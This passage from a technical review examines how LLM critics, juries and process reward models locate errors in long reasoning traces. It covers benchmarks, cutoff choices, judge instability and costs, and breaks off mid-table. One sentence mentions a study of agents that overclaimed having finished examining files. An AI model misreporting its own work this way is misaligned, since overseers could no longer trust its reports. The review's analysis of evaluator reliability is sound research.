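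DeltaBench's comparison can't separate these causes, because it groups whole traces by length and all of the causes may increase together. Researchers could use the existing labels to compare traces with similar numbers of errors, or problems of similar difficulty. Distance is harder to study because, as *ARBOR* points out, the usual automatic measures of looping, overthinking and abandoned ideas don't record how a step depends on earlier ones. Other findings about length also mix these causes, such as the falling agreement between Monte Carlo labels on solutions with more steps.

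### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would put the same error in the same problem and change only the text around it. Suppose a ten-section trace establishes in section 2 that n is even, then uses a formula in section 4 that holds only for odd n. The researchers add 15 correct sections about other parts of the problem, in different places:

| Version | Position of the extra sections | Total sections | Position of the error | Sections from claim to error |
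|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None added | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| B | After the error | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| C | Before the claim | 25 | 19 | 2 |
| D | Between the claim and the error | 25 | 19 | 17 |

At DeltaBench's average section length, version A would have about 2,800 tokens and the others about 6,900, roughly the lengths between which F1 dropped. Comparing A with B shows the effect of more text. B and C differ in the position of the error, and C and D differ only in how far the error is from the claim.

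The researchers could then tell the critic which section to judge, with the rest of the trace still present. If it catches the error in version B only when told where to look, its problem is searching. If it still misses the error in version B but catches it in version A, the extra text is interfering with its judgement. Replacing some correct sections with faulty ones would show the effect of having more errors to list, and repeating the tests on easier and harder problems would show the effect of problem difficulty. An arithmetic slip would be a useful control, since its distance from earlier claims shouldn't matter.

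The extra sections would have to be plausible parts of the trace, because a critic could easily skip obvious padding. They would also have to be free of errors, which is hard to guarantee in advanced mathematics.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses part of this design with human readers. The researchers planted one error in each of 42 otherwise correct traces from nine problems, and checked by hand that there were no others. The error was either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants had to find the error and identify its type, and the study compared six ways of presenting the reasoning. To study length with this method, researchers would vary the amount of surrounding text instead of the presentation, and give the traces to critics.

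Each critic would also have to read each version several times, because it may flag different sections on each reading.

### Different verdicts on the same trace

Wang and colleagues argue that a single judge is unstable on long traces, which they give as a reason to use several. They don't report how often a judge contradicts itself, but readers can calculate it from their scores. They ran gpt-oss-120b three times on the same traces and published the recall of each run, of all the flags combined, and of the flags that appeared in at least two runs.

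On DeltaBench, at least one of the three runs caught 61.5% of the target sections (the wrong or useless ones), and at least two caught 40.5%, so exactly one caught 21.0%. All three caught 24.5%, which is the sum of their recalls (126.5%) minus 61.5% and 40.5%. The table gives the same calculation for Hard2Verify.

| Runs that caught the error | Hard2Verify | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 38.5% |
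| One | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Two | 17.8% | 16.0% |
| All three | 34.6% | 24.5% |

Running this critic twice on the same DeltaBench trace would give noticeably different lists of errors, even though the average scores were similar across the three runs (macro-F1 of 37.9%, 39.7% and 39.7%).

A flag is also more likely to be right when more runs agree on it. On DeltaBench, flags that only one run raised were right about 12% of the time, which is hardly better than random guessing because about 11% of all sections were targets. Flags that all three runs raised were right about a quarter of the time. On Hard2Verify's orderly solutions, even the flags from a single run were right about 69% of the time.

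The two benchmarks differ in much more than length, including how annotators labelled them, so this doesn't prove that longer traces make critics less stable. Wang and colleagues also used a temperature of 1.0, which allows considerable randomness in a model's output.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness but may not remove it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts at that setting. Its verdict changed at least once over ten identical runs on ten of the prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of the outcomes changed when a similar comparison was repeated.

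Other judgements are more stable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 decide whether agents that hadn't finished examining a set of files admitted this, omitted it or claimed otherwise. Claude judged each of 774 runs eight times, and its verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of them. But a stable verdict can rest on unstable reasons. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tested models that checked whether instructions had been followed, and found that their verdicts were over 99% stable while the evidence they cited varied widely. Similarly, a critic might call a trace wrong every time but point to different sections.

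### Combining several readings

Wang and colleagues' jury can combine its independent readings in two ways.

In *deliberation*, a moderator chooses a juror to speak and names a disagreement to address. The juror rereads the trace, then defends its finding, concedes, or raises a new finding. The discussion ends when a full round produces nothing new, everyone agrees, or the arguments start to repeat. A finding is kept if a majority supports it or no one contested it.

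In *consolidation*, one model reads the trace again along with all the jurors' lists. It is told to check every finding against the trace, merge duplicates, add any errors the jurors missed, and ignore how many jurors made a claim.

The table compares the balanced accuracy of these methods with that of simpler ones. Flagging everything scores 50% on this measure. The first four rows use the same three runs of gpt-oss.

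| Method | Hard2Verify | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 74.1% | 60.5% |
| Flags from at least two runs | 73.4% | 60.8% |
| All flags | 80.7% | 61.7% |
| Deliberation | 82.5% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one run | 76.2% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4, one run | 83.9% | 61.8% |

Deliberation raised balanced accuracy over the best single run by eight points on Hard2Verify, but by only one point on DeltaBench, which has longer and messier traces.

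Wang and colleagues report a larger gain on DeltaBench, of 5.8 points, because they use "balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the share of wrong sections that a critic flags and the share of right sections that it leaves alone. Unlike balanced accuracy, it is higher when the two shares are close together. The best single run flagged 43.5% of the wrong sections and left 77.5% of the right ones alone, while the three runs combined scored about 62% on both. Combining the runs therefore raised balanced F1 mainly by flagging more sections, and did little to improve how well the critic told right sections from wrong ones.

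Most of the benefit on Hard2Verify came from having several readings. Keeping every flag gave a balanced F1 of 80.2, compared with 80.3 for consolidation and 82.3 for deliberation. These differences are small given the margin of error, which is about three points on this benchmark of 200 solutions. Consolidation and deliberation also produce a single list without duplicates, which is easier to use, but the scores don't measure that.

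The readings could all come from the same model. A mixed jury of five small and medium-sized open models scored 80.8, slightly below the three runs of gpt-oss. A jury also added little to a strong critic. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone and 84.4 with four other models.

The cost depends heavily on the prices of the models. For the 200 Hard2Verify solutions, using list prices from July 2026:

| Method | Model calls | Total tokens | Cost |
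|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one run | 200 | 4.2 million | $79.13 |
| Three gpt-oss runs, consolidation | 800 | 14.3 million | $6.50 |
| Three gpt-oss runs, deliberation | 2,173 | 31.9 million | $12.35 |

Deliberation used 7.6 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost about a sixth as much. Keeping all the flags would cost less than consolidation, since it needs only the first 600 calls. The saving comes from using a cheap model, and a jury of expensive models would cost far more than a single run. Deliberation is slow because the jurors run one after another.

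Longer traces would cost more to check. An extra 11,000 tokens adds less than a fifth of a cent each time gpt-oss reads the trace, but jurors may also write more, and output made up most of the cost of both jury methods.

### A comparison with long agent runs

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, produce another kind of long record. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models on finding the first mistake in these records. Their benchmark, Traverse, covers software engineering, computer use and data analysis in biology.

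The table gives the best model's score on each measure. The last column gives the F1 that a model would get for judging whether a run failed if it flagged every run.

| Type of run | Average steps in failed runs | First mistake found | F1 for failed runs | F1 from flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12 | 63.2% | 80.0% | 54% |
| Software engineering | 28 | 26.8% | 69.9% | 68% |
| Computer use | 35 | 32.3% | 88.2% | 86% |

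The models found the first mistake much more often in the short biology runs than in the longer runs, where their answers were often close. When Rahman and colleagues accepted any answer within three steps of the mistake, the best scores rose to 49% in software engineering and 54% in computer use.

Length may also affect how well models judge whether a run failed, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. Their reason is that F1 was much higher for computer-use runs than for software-engineering runs of similar length. But about 75% of the computer-use runs had failed, compared with 51% of the software-engineering runs, and a higher failure rate makes a high F1 easier to get. In both groups, the best model was only two or three points better than flagging every run as a failure, whereas in the biology runs it was 26 points better.

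The comparison has the same weakness as DeltaBench's, because the tasks change along with the length. It also includes only 38 failed biology runs, and a random guess is more likely to hit the right step in a shorter run. Rahman and colleagues say that errors in locating the mistake were also largest on the longest runs of each type, but the paper's only support for this is a placeholder where a figure should be.

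Agent runs differ from reasoning traces in what a step contains and in what counts as a mistake. An agent's step combines a thought, an action and the environment's response, so a failed test or an error message can reveal a mistake. In a trace on a mathematics problem, the critic usually has only the model's reasoning. A model can also withdraw a claim by writing that it was wrong, but an agent may not be able to undo an action such as deleting a file. Traverse counts a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any route to a solution, so it would not count a harmless arithmetic slip, which DeltaBench would.

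### Traces longer than those in DeltaBench

DeltaBench's longest trace is only about as long as Nemotron 3 Super's average trace on AIME 2026, and models can write several times as much on research problems. The best results for 2026 critics are on Hard2Verify, where half of the solutions are under 1,400 tokens long.

These longer traces will probably be at least as hard for critics to check, since most of the possible causes of the drop get worse with length. It is unknown how much harder they will be, because the decline may level off and newer critics may handle long text better than those He and colleagues tested in early 2025.

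Rates from DeltaBench may not apply to other traces either. If a critic flagged sections as often as a single gpt-oss run did on DeltaBench, it would flag about 11 of the 47 sections in a 13,000-token trace. The four-model jury that Wang and colleagues ran on the Nemotron traces flagged an average of 4.5 steps per trace. Those steps were smaller than DeltaBench's sections, and most of the traces reached the right answer, so the difference doesn't show that the jury was more precise.

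The jury's findings suggest that distance matters in traces of this length. The most common defect, accounting for 927 of 3,384 (27%), was long reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected. To find the source of such an error, a critic has to trace a wrong conclusion back to a claim that may be thousands of tokens earlier. No human annotators have checked these findings, so the jury may have missed the kinds of error it finds hardest to detect.

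## Scoring a trace step by step with a reward model

To flag errors with a process reward model (PRM), researchers have to choose a score cutoff, and that choice can change the results as much as switching to a different PRM.

### From scores to flags

The simplest rule is a fixed cutoff, such as the 0.5 used in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Researchers can also tune the rule on labelled data. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tried several rules for each model and kept the rule and threshold with the highest F1 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. One rule uses the change in score between consecutive steps instead of the score itself.

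The rules can give different results when a trace corrects itself. Suppose a model makes a mistake in step 3, builds on it in step 4 and corrects it in step 5, and a PRM scores the five steps 0.9, 0.85, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.8. A cutoff of 0.5 flags steps 3 and 4, which matches labels that follow error propagation. A rule that flags any fall of more than 0.3 flags only step 3, where the mistake began.

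He and colleagues didn't want to borrow a cutoff from ProcessBench, because its short solutions are so different from DeltaBench's traces. They calculated one from each PRM's scores on DeltaBench:

t = μ − σ

Here μ is the mean of the PRM's scores over the whole dataset and σ is their standard deviation. Any section that scores below t is flagged. They also tried the 5% quantile, the value that 5% of the scores fall below.

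| PRM | Recall, μ − σ | Precision, μ − σ | F1, μ − σ | Recall, 5% | Precision, 5% | F1, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% | 73.9% | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4% | 65.1% | 33.5% | 40.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data | 11.7% | 15.6% | 12.0% | 56.1% | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data | 9.6% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 51.5% | 23.2% | 29.7% |
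| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 46.8% | 19.5% | 24.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 46.1% | 18.7% | 23.5% |

With the first cutoff, the best PRM's F1 is more than 11 points below the 40.8% of GPT-4-turbo, the best prompted critic. With the 5% cutoff, the same PRM scores almost six points higher than GPT-4-turbo.

Precision rose along with recall, although flagging more sections usually lowers precision. This is probably because precision is averaged across traces. A trace with no flags has a precision of zero, and the looser cutoff leaves fewer such traces.

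He et al. distrust the higher scores because a quantile threshold makes the PRM flag a fixed proportion of sections as wrong. That helps on DeltaBench, where nearly every trace contains errors, but on sound traces every flag would be a false alarm. However, the μ − σ threshold doesn't depend on how many sections are wrong either. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would flag about 16% of sections regardless of the traces' quality.

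The μ − σ cutoff can also make a PRM look worse than it is. If a PRM's scores range from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the cutoff is −0.05, so no section can fall below it. Something similar may have happened to the Skywork PRMs, whose 5% cutoffs were only about 0.03. Their μ − σ cutoffs must have been even lower, since those cutoffs caught far fewer errors.

A fairer test would calculate the cutoff from some of DeltaBench's traces and apply it unchanged to the rest. The cutoff would still suit long traces, but it wouldn't depend on the traces used to test the PRM.

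### What the 5% can't mean

The 5% can't be a share of DeltaBench's sections. The benchmark has about 19,800 sections (1,236 traces averaging 16 each), so a 5% cutoff would flag about 990 of them, or fewer than one per trace.

Recall for a single trace can't exceed 1, and it is zero if the PRM finds none of the errors. An average recall of 73.9% over 1,236 traces therefore requires correct flags in at least 913 different traces. Fewer than 80 of the 990 flags would then be false alarms, and average precision would be about 70% or more, but the published figure is 39.8%.

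One possible explanation is that the researchers took the quantile over steps, then flagged a section if any step fell below the cutoff. If low scores were spread at random, a ten-step section would have a 40% chance of containing at least one low score (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The paper doesn't describe such a procedure, so this is a guess.

The F1 of 46.5% may still be correct for the PRM's flags, but without knowing how many sections the PRM flagged, readers can't tell how much of the score came from flagging many of them.

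### Ranking the sections

He and colleagues also used a measure that needs no cutoff. *HitRate@k* takes the k sections with the lowest scores in a trace and asks how many of them are wrong, compared with the most that could be:

HitRate@k = (wrong sections among the k lowest) / min(k, number of wrong sections)

In the invented trace used earlier, sections 5, 9 and 12 of 16 are wrong. Suppose a PRM gives its five lowest scores to sections 9, 7, 5, 14 and 12, starting with the lowest. HitRate@1 is 1 because section 9 is wrong. HitRate@3 is 0.67 because two of the three lowest-scoring sections are wrong. HitRate@5 is 1 because the five lowest-scoring sections include all three wrong ones. A random ranking would average 0.19 for k = 1 and k = 3, and 0.31 for k = 5.

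| PRM | HitRate@1 | HitRate@3 | HitRate@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.2% | 69.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 41.1% | 62.7% | 75.7% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 31.9% | 53.8% | 69.2% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 31.6% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data | 12.6% | 48.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data | 9.0% | 43.0% | 65.3% |

The Qwen PRMs lead again, and the 7-billion-parameter version again beats the one ten times its size. He et al. describe the rankings as quite similar to those by F1, but the Skywork PRMs, which had the lowest F1 with either cutoff, both outperform the Llama PRMs at k = 1 and k = 3.

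The Llama PRMs improve sharply from k = 1 to k = 3. They may often give their lowest score to a harmless section, such as one that restates the problem, and rank the others more sensibly.

HitRate suits a reviewer with limited time, since five sections of a DeltaBench trace come to about 1,400 tokens, less than a third of the average trace. But it doesn't test whether a PRM can recognize a trace without errors, because every trace has a lowest-scoring section.

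It gives another reason to doubt the 5%. Recall can't be higher than HitRate for the same flags, so flagging the three lowest sections in every trace would give Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B a recall of at most 69%. Reaching 74% probably took about four flags per trace, or a quarter of the sections.

### The same PRM on short solutions and on traces

Chen and colleagues' test on equal numbers of right and wrong steps also included two PRMs trained on short solutions.

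| PRM | PRM800K: wrong steps flagged | PRM800K: right steps flagged | DeltaBench: wrong steps flagged | DeltaBench: right steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 44.8% | 44.8% | 98.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 72.8% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 9.9% |

On long traces, Math-Shepherd's PRM rejected nearly everything, while the Qwen PRM accepted most steps, including nearly three-quarters of the wrong ones. The Qwen PRM had been well balanced on short solutions, which supports He and colleagues' decision not to reuse a cutoff from another dataset.

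A different cutoff might balance the Qwen PRM's two error rates again, but it probably wouldn't restore the model's accuracy. Its average accuracy on right and wrong steps fell from 73.6% to 58.5%. It still beat the ordinary prompted critics in this test, none of which exceeded 51%, and came close to the 60.5% of Chen and colleagues' trained critic.

### Trouble with traces but not final responses

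In June 2025, Zou and colleagues looked for the cause of this weakness. They took 1,000 problems with outputs from both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini Flash Thinking, used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score every step, and averaged the scores for each trace. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher on average, but the two models' scores overlapped heavily. The two models were easier to tell apart when the PRM scored only their final responses.

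This is indirect evidence about errors, because nobody had labelled which traces were better. If the two models' traces were similar in quality, their scores should overlap.

A second experiment tested how well PRMs select training data. The researchers used each of four PRMs to pick the best 1,000 of 59,000 Gemini traces, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning on random traces and on 1,000 examples chosen by people. The last row shows their own PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B.

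| Training data chosen by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| Random choice | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
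| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, final responses only | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 84.8% | 47.5% |

The existing PRMs mostly chose worse data than people did, and Math-Shepherd's choices were worse than random ones on all four tests. The largest Qwen PRM did slightly better when it scored only the final responses. Zou and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs are better suited to final responses because developers trained them on similar text. However, the differences on AIME are small, since one problem is worth 3.3 points in the 2024 set and 6.7 in the 2025 set, for which the researchers used 15 problems.

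### How ReasonFlux-PRM learns to score steps

To train a PRM for traces, Zou and colleagues needed a target score for each step, which they calculated by combining three scores. In these scores, s(t) is step t of the trace, a(t) is step t of the final response, and Φ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

**Alignment** is the similarity between a step of the trace and a step of the final response:

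alignment(t) = sim(Φ(s(t)), Φ(a(t)))

The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so texts on the same subject score high. The score is meant to reward relevant steps and penalize hallucinated or off-topic ones.

For **quality**, a strong language model such as GPT-4o judges the step's logic, given the problem, the earlier steps and the final response. Zou and colleagues added this measure so that a useful step wouldn't score too low just because it was unlike the final response.

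**Coherence** compares a step's similarity to the previous step with the previous step's similarity to steps s′ from unrelated traces:

coherence(t) = log [ exp(sim(Φ(s(t−1)), Φ(s(t))) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(Φ(s(t−1)), Φ(s′)) / τ) ]

The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. A step scores high if it continues the previous one and low if it abruptly changes the subject.

The target for the step is a weighted average of the three scores. Each score's weight is its exponential divided by the sum of all three exponentials (a *softmax*), so the highest score gets the most weight.

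The trace as a whole also gets a reward. GPT-4o or a similar model extracts the general strategy from the trace and final response, another model tries to solve the problem N times using that strategy, and the reward is the share of correct attempts. This tests whether the strategy works, so a trace with a sound strategy and an arithmetic error could still get the full reward.

The PRM's overall score for a trace is the average of the step scores plus α times the trace-level score, where α is a constant that the researchers choose.

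### Steps that agree with a wrong answer

Alignment is misleading when the final response is wrong, because a mistake that the model repeats in its response will look relevant and a sound attempt that it dropped will look off-topic. Coherence can make this worse, because a step where the model withdraws a claim and starts again breaks with the text before it.

The next table applies the softmax to two invented steps. It assumes that all three scores run from 0 to 1, although the coherence formula can give values outside that range.

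| Step | Alignment | Quality | Coherence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake repeated in the final response | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Sound attempt that the model drops | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The mistake gets the higher target even though the judging model identified it correctly. A low quality score may be the only sign of an error, but the softmax gives the lowest score the least weight. A plain average would also give the mistake the higher value here, 0.60 to 0.43.

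How often this happens depends on where the errors are. *ReasoningFlow* found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer. If the final response leaves those steps out, low alignment could help identify them. But another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and the response is most likely to repeat those steps. Alignment may therefore be better at detecting harmless errors than the ones that matter. A language model labeled the steps as right or wrong, so the percentages are approximate.

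The alignment formula is also hard to apply in practice. It pairs step t of the trace with step t of the response, and Zou and colleagues assume that both have the same number of steps. A real trace can have over a hundred steps and its final response fewer than ten, so most of the trace's steps would have no natural counterpart in the response.

### What ReasonFlux-PRM improved

ReasonFlux-PRM's selection matched or beat the human selection on all four tests, with an average gain of 4.7 percentage points. The abstract has a larger average gain for fine-tuning, 12.1%, but the baseline isn't specified there.

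The PRM also helped as a reward in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with rewards based on correct answers alone, then with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B or ReasonFlux-PRM added. These results are more reliable than the AIME scores above because they are averages of 16 runs.

| Model and reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
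| Qwen2.5-7B, answers only | 12.9% | 11.1% | 73.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen PRM | 12.9% | 13.3% | 74.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with ReasonFlux-PRM | 16.3% | 17.1% | 77.2% | 34.9% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, answers only | 50.2% | 38.3% | 89.6% | 47.1% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, with Qwen PRM | 51.2% | 40.8% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, with ReasonFlux-PRM | 54.6% | 44.2% | 94.8% | 51.6% |

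In Best-of-N selection, ReasonFlux-PRM's advantage over other PRMs grew as it had more answers to choose from. The reported average gain was 6.3%.

None of these experiments compares the PRM's step scores with human labels, so they don't show that it locates errors better. A PRM could choose good training data by favouring clear, relevant traces with sound strategies, even if it couldn't identify which line was wrong. Averaging the step scores also hides single mistakes. In a trace of 154 steps, lowering one step's score from 1 to 0 changes the average by less than 0.01.

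Tests with different values of α suggest that the trace-level score contributed much of the benefit. With α at 0.1, so that the step scores dominated, training on the selected data gave 26.7% on AIME 2024 and 6.7% on AIME 2025. Raising α to 0.8 gave 40.0% and 33.3%. The difference on MATH500 was much smaller, 81.2% against 83.6%. The main results list 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 84.8% on MATH500, but none of the four α values tested gave both, so they may combine the best figures from different settings.

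### Training on several judgements per step

Four months before ReasonFlux-PRM, Tan, Yao and colleagues (*AURORA*, 2025) tried to make a PRM that would work on the output of many different models. They collected about 690,000 solutions from five models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divided these into logical steps, then judged every step using the correct answer as a reference.

To reduce the effect of any one prompt, they used *ensemble prompting*, sampling several judgements with each of three prompts. They took the majority verdict for each prompt and averaged the three verdicts. If two prompts led to "right" and one to "wrong", the step's label was 0.67.

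The prompts told the judge to mark a step wrong if it relied on an earlier error, as error propagation requires. They had no explicit rule for a trace that recovers from an error. The judge also had to reject any step that used an unrelated or inapplicable conclusion, even a true one, so it might reject steps in a dead end.

The resulting PRM, Universal-PRM-7B, can also use a reference answer, a technique Tan and colleagues call *reverse verification*. They included the correct answer in half of the training examples so that the PRM would learn to work with or without it. They report that the PRM did better with the answer but was still effective without it. Reference answers are usually available in reinforcement learning, but someone checking a model's work on an unsolved problem won't have one.

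Showing a judge the reference answer may bias the labels. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a PRM scored 66.4 on ProcessBench when trained on labels made with reference answers, and 67.5 when trained on labels made by voting on each step separately. The paper's explanation is that a judge who knows the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and reject sound ones when it doesn't.

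The gap was wider for PRMs that write out their reasoning before scoring (65.7 against 63.2). On 788 steps, human labels agreed with the voted labels 89% of the time and with single judgements 76%. But the paper reports no such check for labels made with reference answers, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

### UniversalBench

Tan and colleagues also built their own test, UniversalBench, which has 1,849 answers to 662 mathematics problems, with human labels on every step. Its long answers come from QwQ and INF-o1, another early reasoning-trained model. The researchers split these answers at blank lines and merged every five paragraphs into one step, giving an average of 19.1 steps per answer.

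The scores are *weighted F1*, which normally means calculating F1 separately for right and wrong steps, then averaging the two in proportion to how common each kind of step is. The table includes all four groups of long answers and, for comparison, the short answers to olympiad problems.

| PRM | AIME, long | AMC, long | IMO, long | Olympiads, long | Olympiads, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B | 59.5 | 76.2 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 80.2 |
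| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 57.1 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 54.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 61.6 | 45.3 | 60.2 | 73.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 60.0 | 14.1 | 57.6 | 49.3 | 24.3 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 18.7 | 34.6 | 23.7 | 11.3 | 45.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 24.0 | 13.2 | 21.8 | 16.5 | 61.7 |

Universal-PRM-7B had the best average on long answers, 66.0, against 58.6 for the next best model. This is good evidence that more varied training data helps, although it is unclear from the paper whether the model received reference answers in this comparison. If it did, the others were at a disadvantage.

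The olympiad columns allow a rough comparison of long and short answers to problems from the same collection. Universal-PRM-7B scored about 15 points lower on the long answers, and the two Qwen PRMs scored 14 and 19 points lower. Training on varied outputs raised the scores on long answers but didn't close the gap with short ones.

Math-Shepherd's PRM came first on AIME and close to last on AMC. A difference in the share of wrong steps may explain this, since the same PRM flagged nearly every step in Chen and colleagues' test. Flagging every step in a group would give a weighted F1 of 60 if 72% of the steps were wrong, but about 14 if only 30% were.

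### PRMs from late 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that PRMs did especially badly on traces in which the model makes an error, then notices and corrects it. The paper attributes this to training labels that mark every step after an error as wrong.

Increasing the PRMs from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made them worse, whereas models that give one score to the whole output improved with size. The paper suggests that a larger PRM learns the faulty assumption more thoroughly. This might also explain why Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM did worse than the smaller one on DeltaBench.

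The same paper argues that a PRM's error in judging a whole trace grows with the number of steps. For example, suppose a PRM scores every sound step 0.99 and multiplies the scores to judge the trace. An error-free trace of 16 steps then gets 0.85, while one of 154 steps gets 0.21. This is compatible with PRMs' steady performance across trace lengths on DeltaBench, where flagging sections doesn't require combining their scores.

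*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) trains a reward model on pairwise comparisons of traces. The paper criticizes ReasonFlux-PRM for relying on similarity between neighbouring steps and on absolute scores, which are hard to keep consistent. Its model treats a trace as a graph and scores its overall organization. But all of the training traces reached the correct answer, and the comparisons showed which trace was better without identifying wrong steps, so the model isn't designed to locate errors.

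For most of the newer PRMs discussed here, the only published error-finding results are on ProcessBench. These include *ScalePRM*, Xie and colleagues' PRM, and the PRMs in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. In the last paper, from September 2026, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall score. Yang and colleagues, however, tested their PRM, which was trained with propagation and cessation labels, on steps from traces.

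A high score on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee a high score on traces. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points above the Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, but on UniversalBench's long answers it scored about five points below that PRM on average.

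## Checking a shortened or restructured trace

Researchers can change the text that a critic or PRM reads instead of training a better one. A language model can cut a trace down to the steps that support the answer, or keep the whole trace and mark how its parts connect. Both methods should help if critics fail mainly because traces are long and messy, but they will help less if the mathematics is too hard for the critic.

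### Reducing a trace to a short solution

In December 2025, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, described a verifier that reads a summary in place of the trace. The method has three stages:

1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models write 8 to 12 traces for each mathematics problem.
2. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites each trace as an orderly solution, usually of 5 to 15 steps. It keeps the calculations and case analyses, but drops failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that the model later rejected.
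3. The verifier reads the problem and the summary, then names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. It also explains its verdict.

The researchers first tried using the models' final responses as summaries, but these left out crucial intermediate steps. Changing the prompt didn't fix this, so they used DeepSeek-V3 to summarize the traces instead.

The verifier started as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had an F1 of only 16% as a critic on DeltaBench. Wu and colleagues trained it with expert labels in several rounds. To choose which summaries the experts should label, they ran the current verifier several times on each one and calculated its consistency:

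consistency = runs that gave the most common answer / all runs

If a verifier finds an error at step 2 in three of eight runs, at step 4 in three and no error in two, the consistency is 3/8, or 0.375. Most of the summaries sent to the experts had a consistency below 0.25 in the first stage and below 0.5 in the second. Another fifth had high consistency and were included because a verifier can be consistently wrong.

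Three experts judged each summary using a reference solution. The researchers kept a label only if all three found the summary correct, or if at least two found errors within two steps of each other. The experts ignored flaws that two or three sentences could fix.

The experts gave only short explanations, so the researchers had the verifier and other models write full critiques. They trained the verifier on the critiques that named the same step as the experts. In the last round they added reinforcement learning, with this reward:

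- −1 if the verifier approved a flawed summary or rejected a sound one
- λ^d otherwise, where d is the number of steps between the verifier's answer and the experts', and λ is a constant between 0 and 1

If λ were 0.5, a verifier would earn 1 for finding the exact step and 0.25 for missing it by two steps, so a near miss would still earn some reward.

Without reference answers, the original model gave exactly the right verdict on 61.7% of test summaries, and the verifier did no better after one round (60.9%) but reached 64.4% after two and 71.9% at the end. Reinforcement learning accounted for about three points of the final gain.

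### Scores on OPV-Bench

Wu and colleagues collected over 40,000 expert-labelled summaries and set aside about 2,200 as a test set called OPV-Bench. About half of the summaries in the test set contain an error. The problems include about 200 at school level, 800 from high-school competitions and 1,200 from undergraduate mathematics. The summaries average about seven steps. The errors occurred naturally, but the experts looked for them in the summaries, not in the original traces.

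In the paper's abstract, the verifier has an F1 of 83.1, compared with 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger model. This F1 measures how well a critic recognizes sound solutions, and it gives full credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if the critic names the wrong step. The next table, calculated from the detailed results, instead shows how often each critic found errors. All the critics worked without reference answers, and each verdict is the majority of eight runs.

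| Critic | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Exact first error named |
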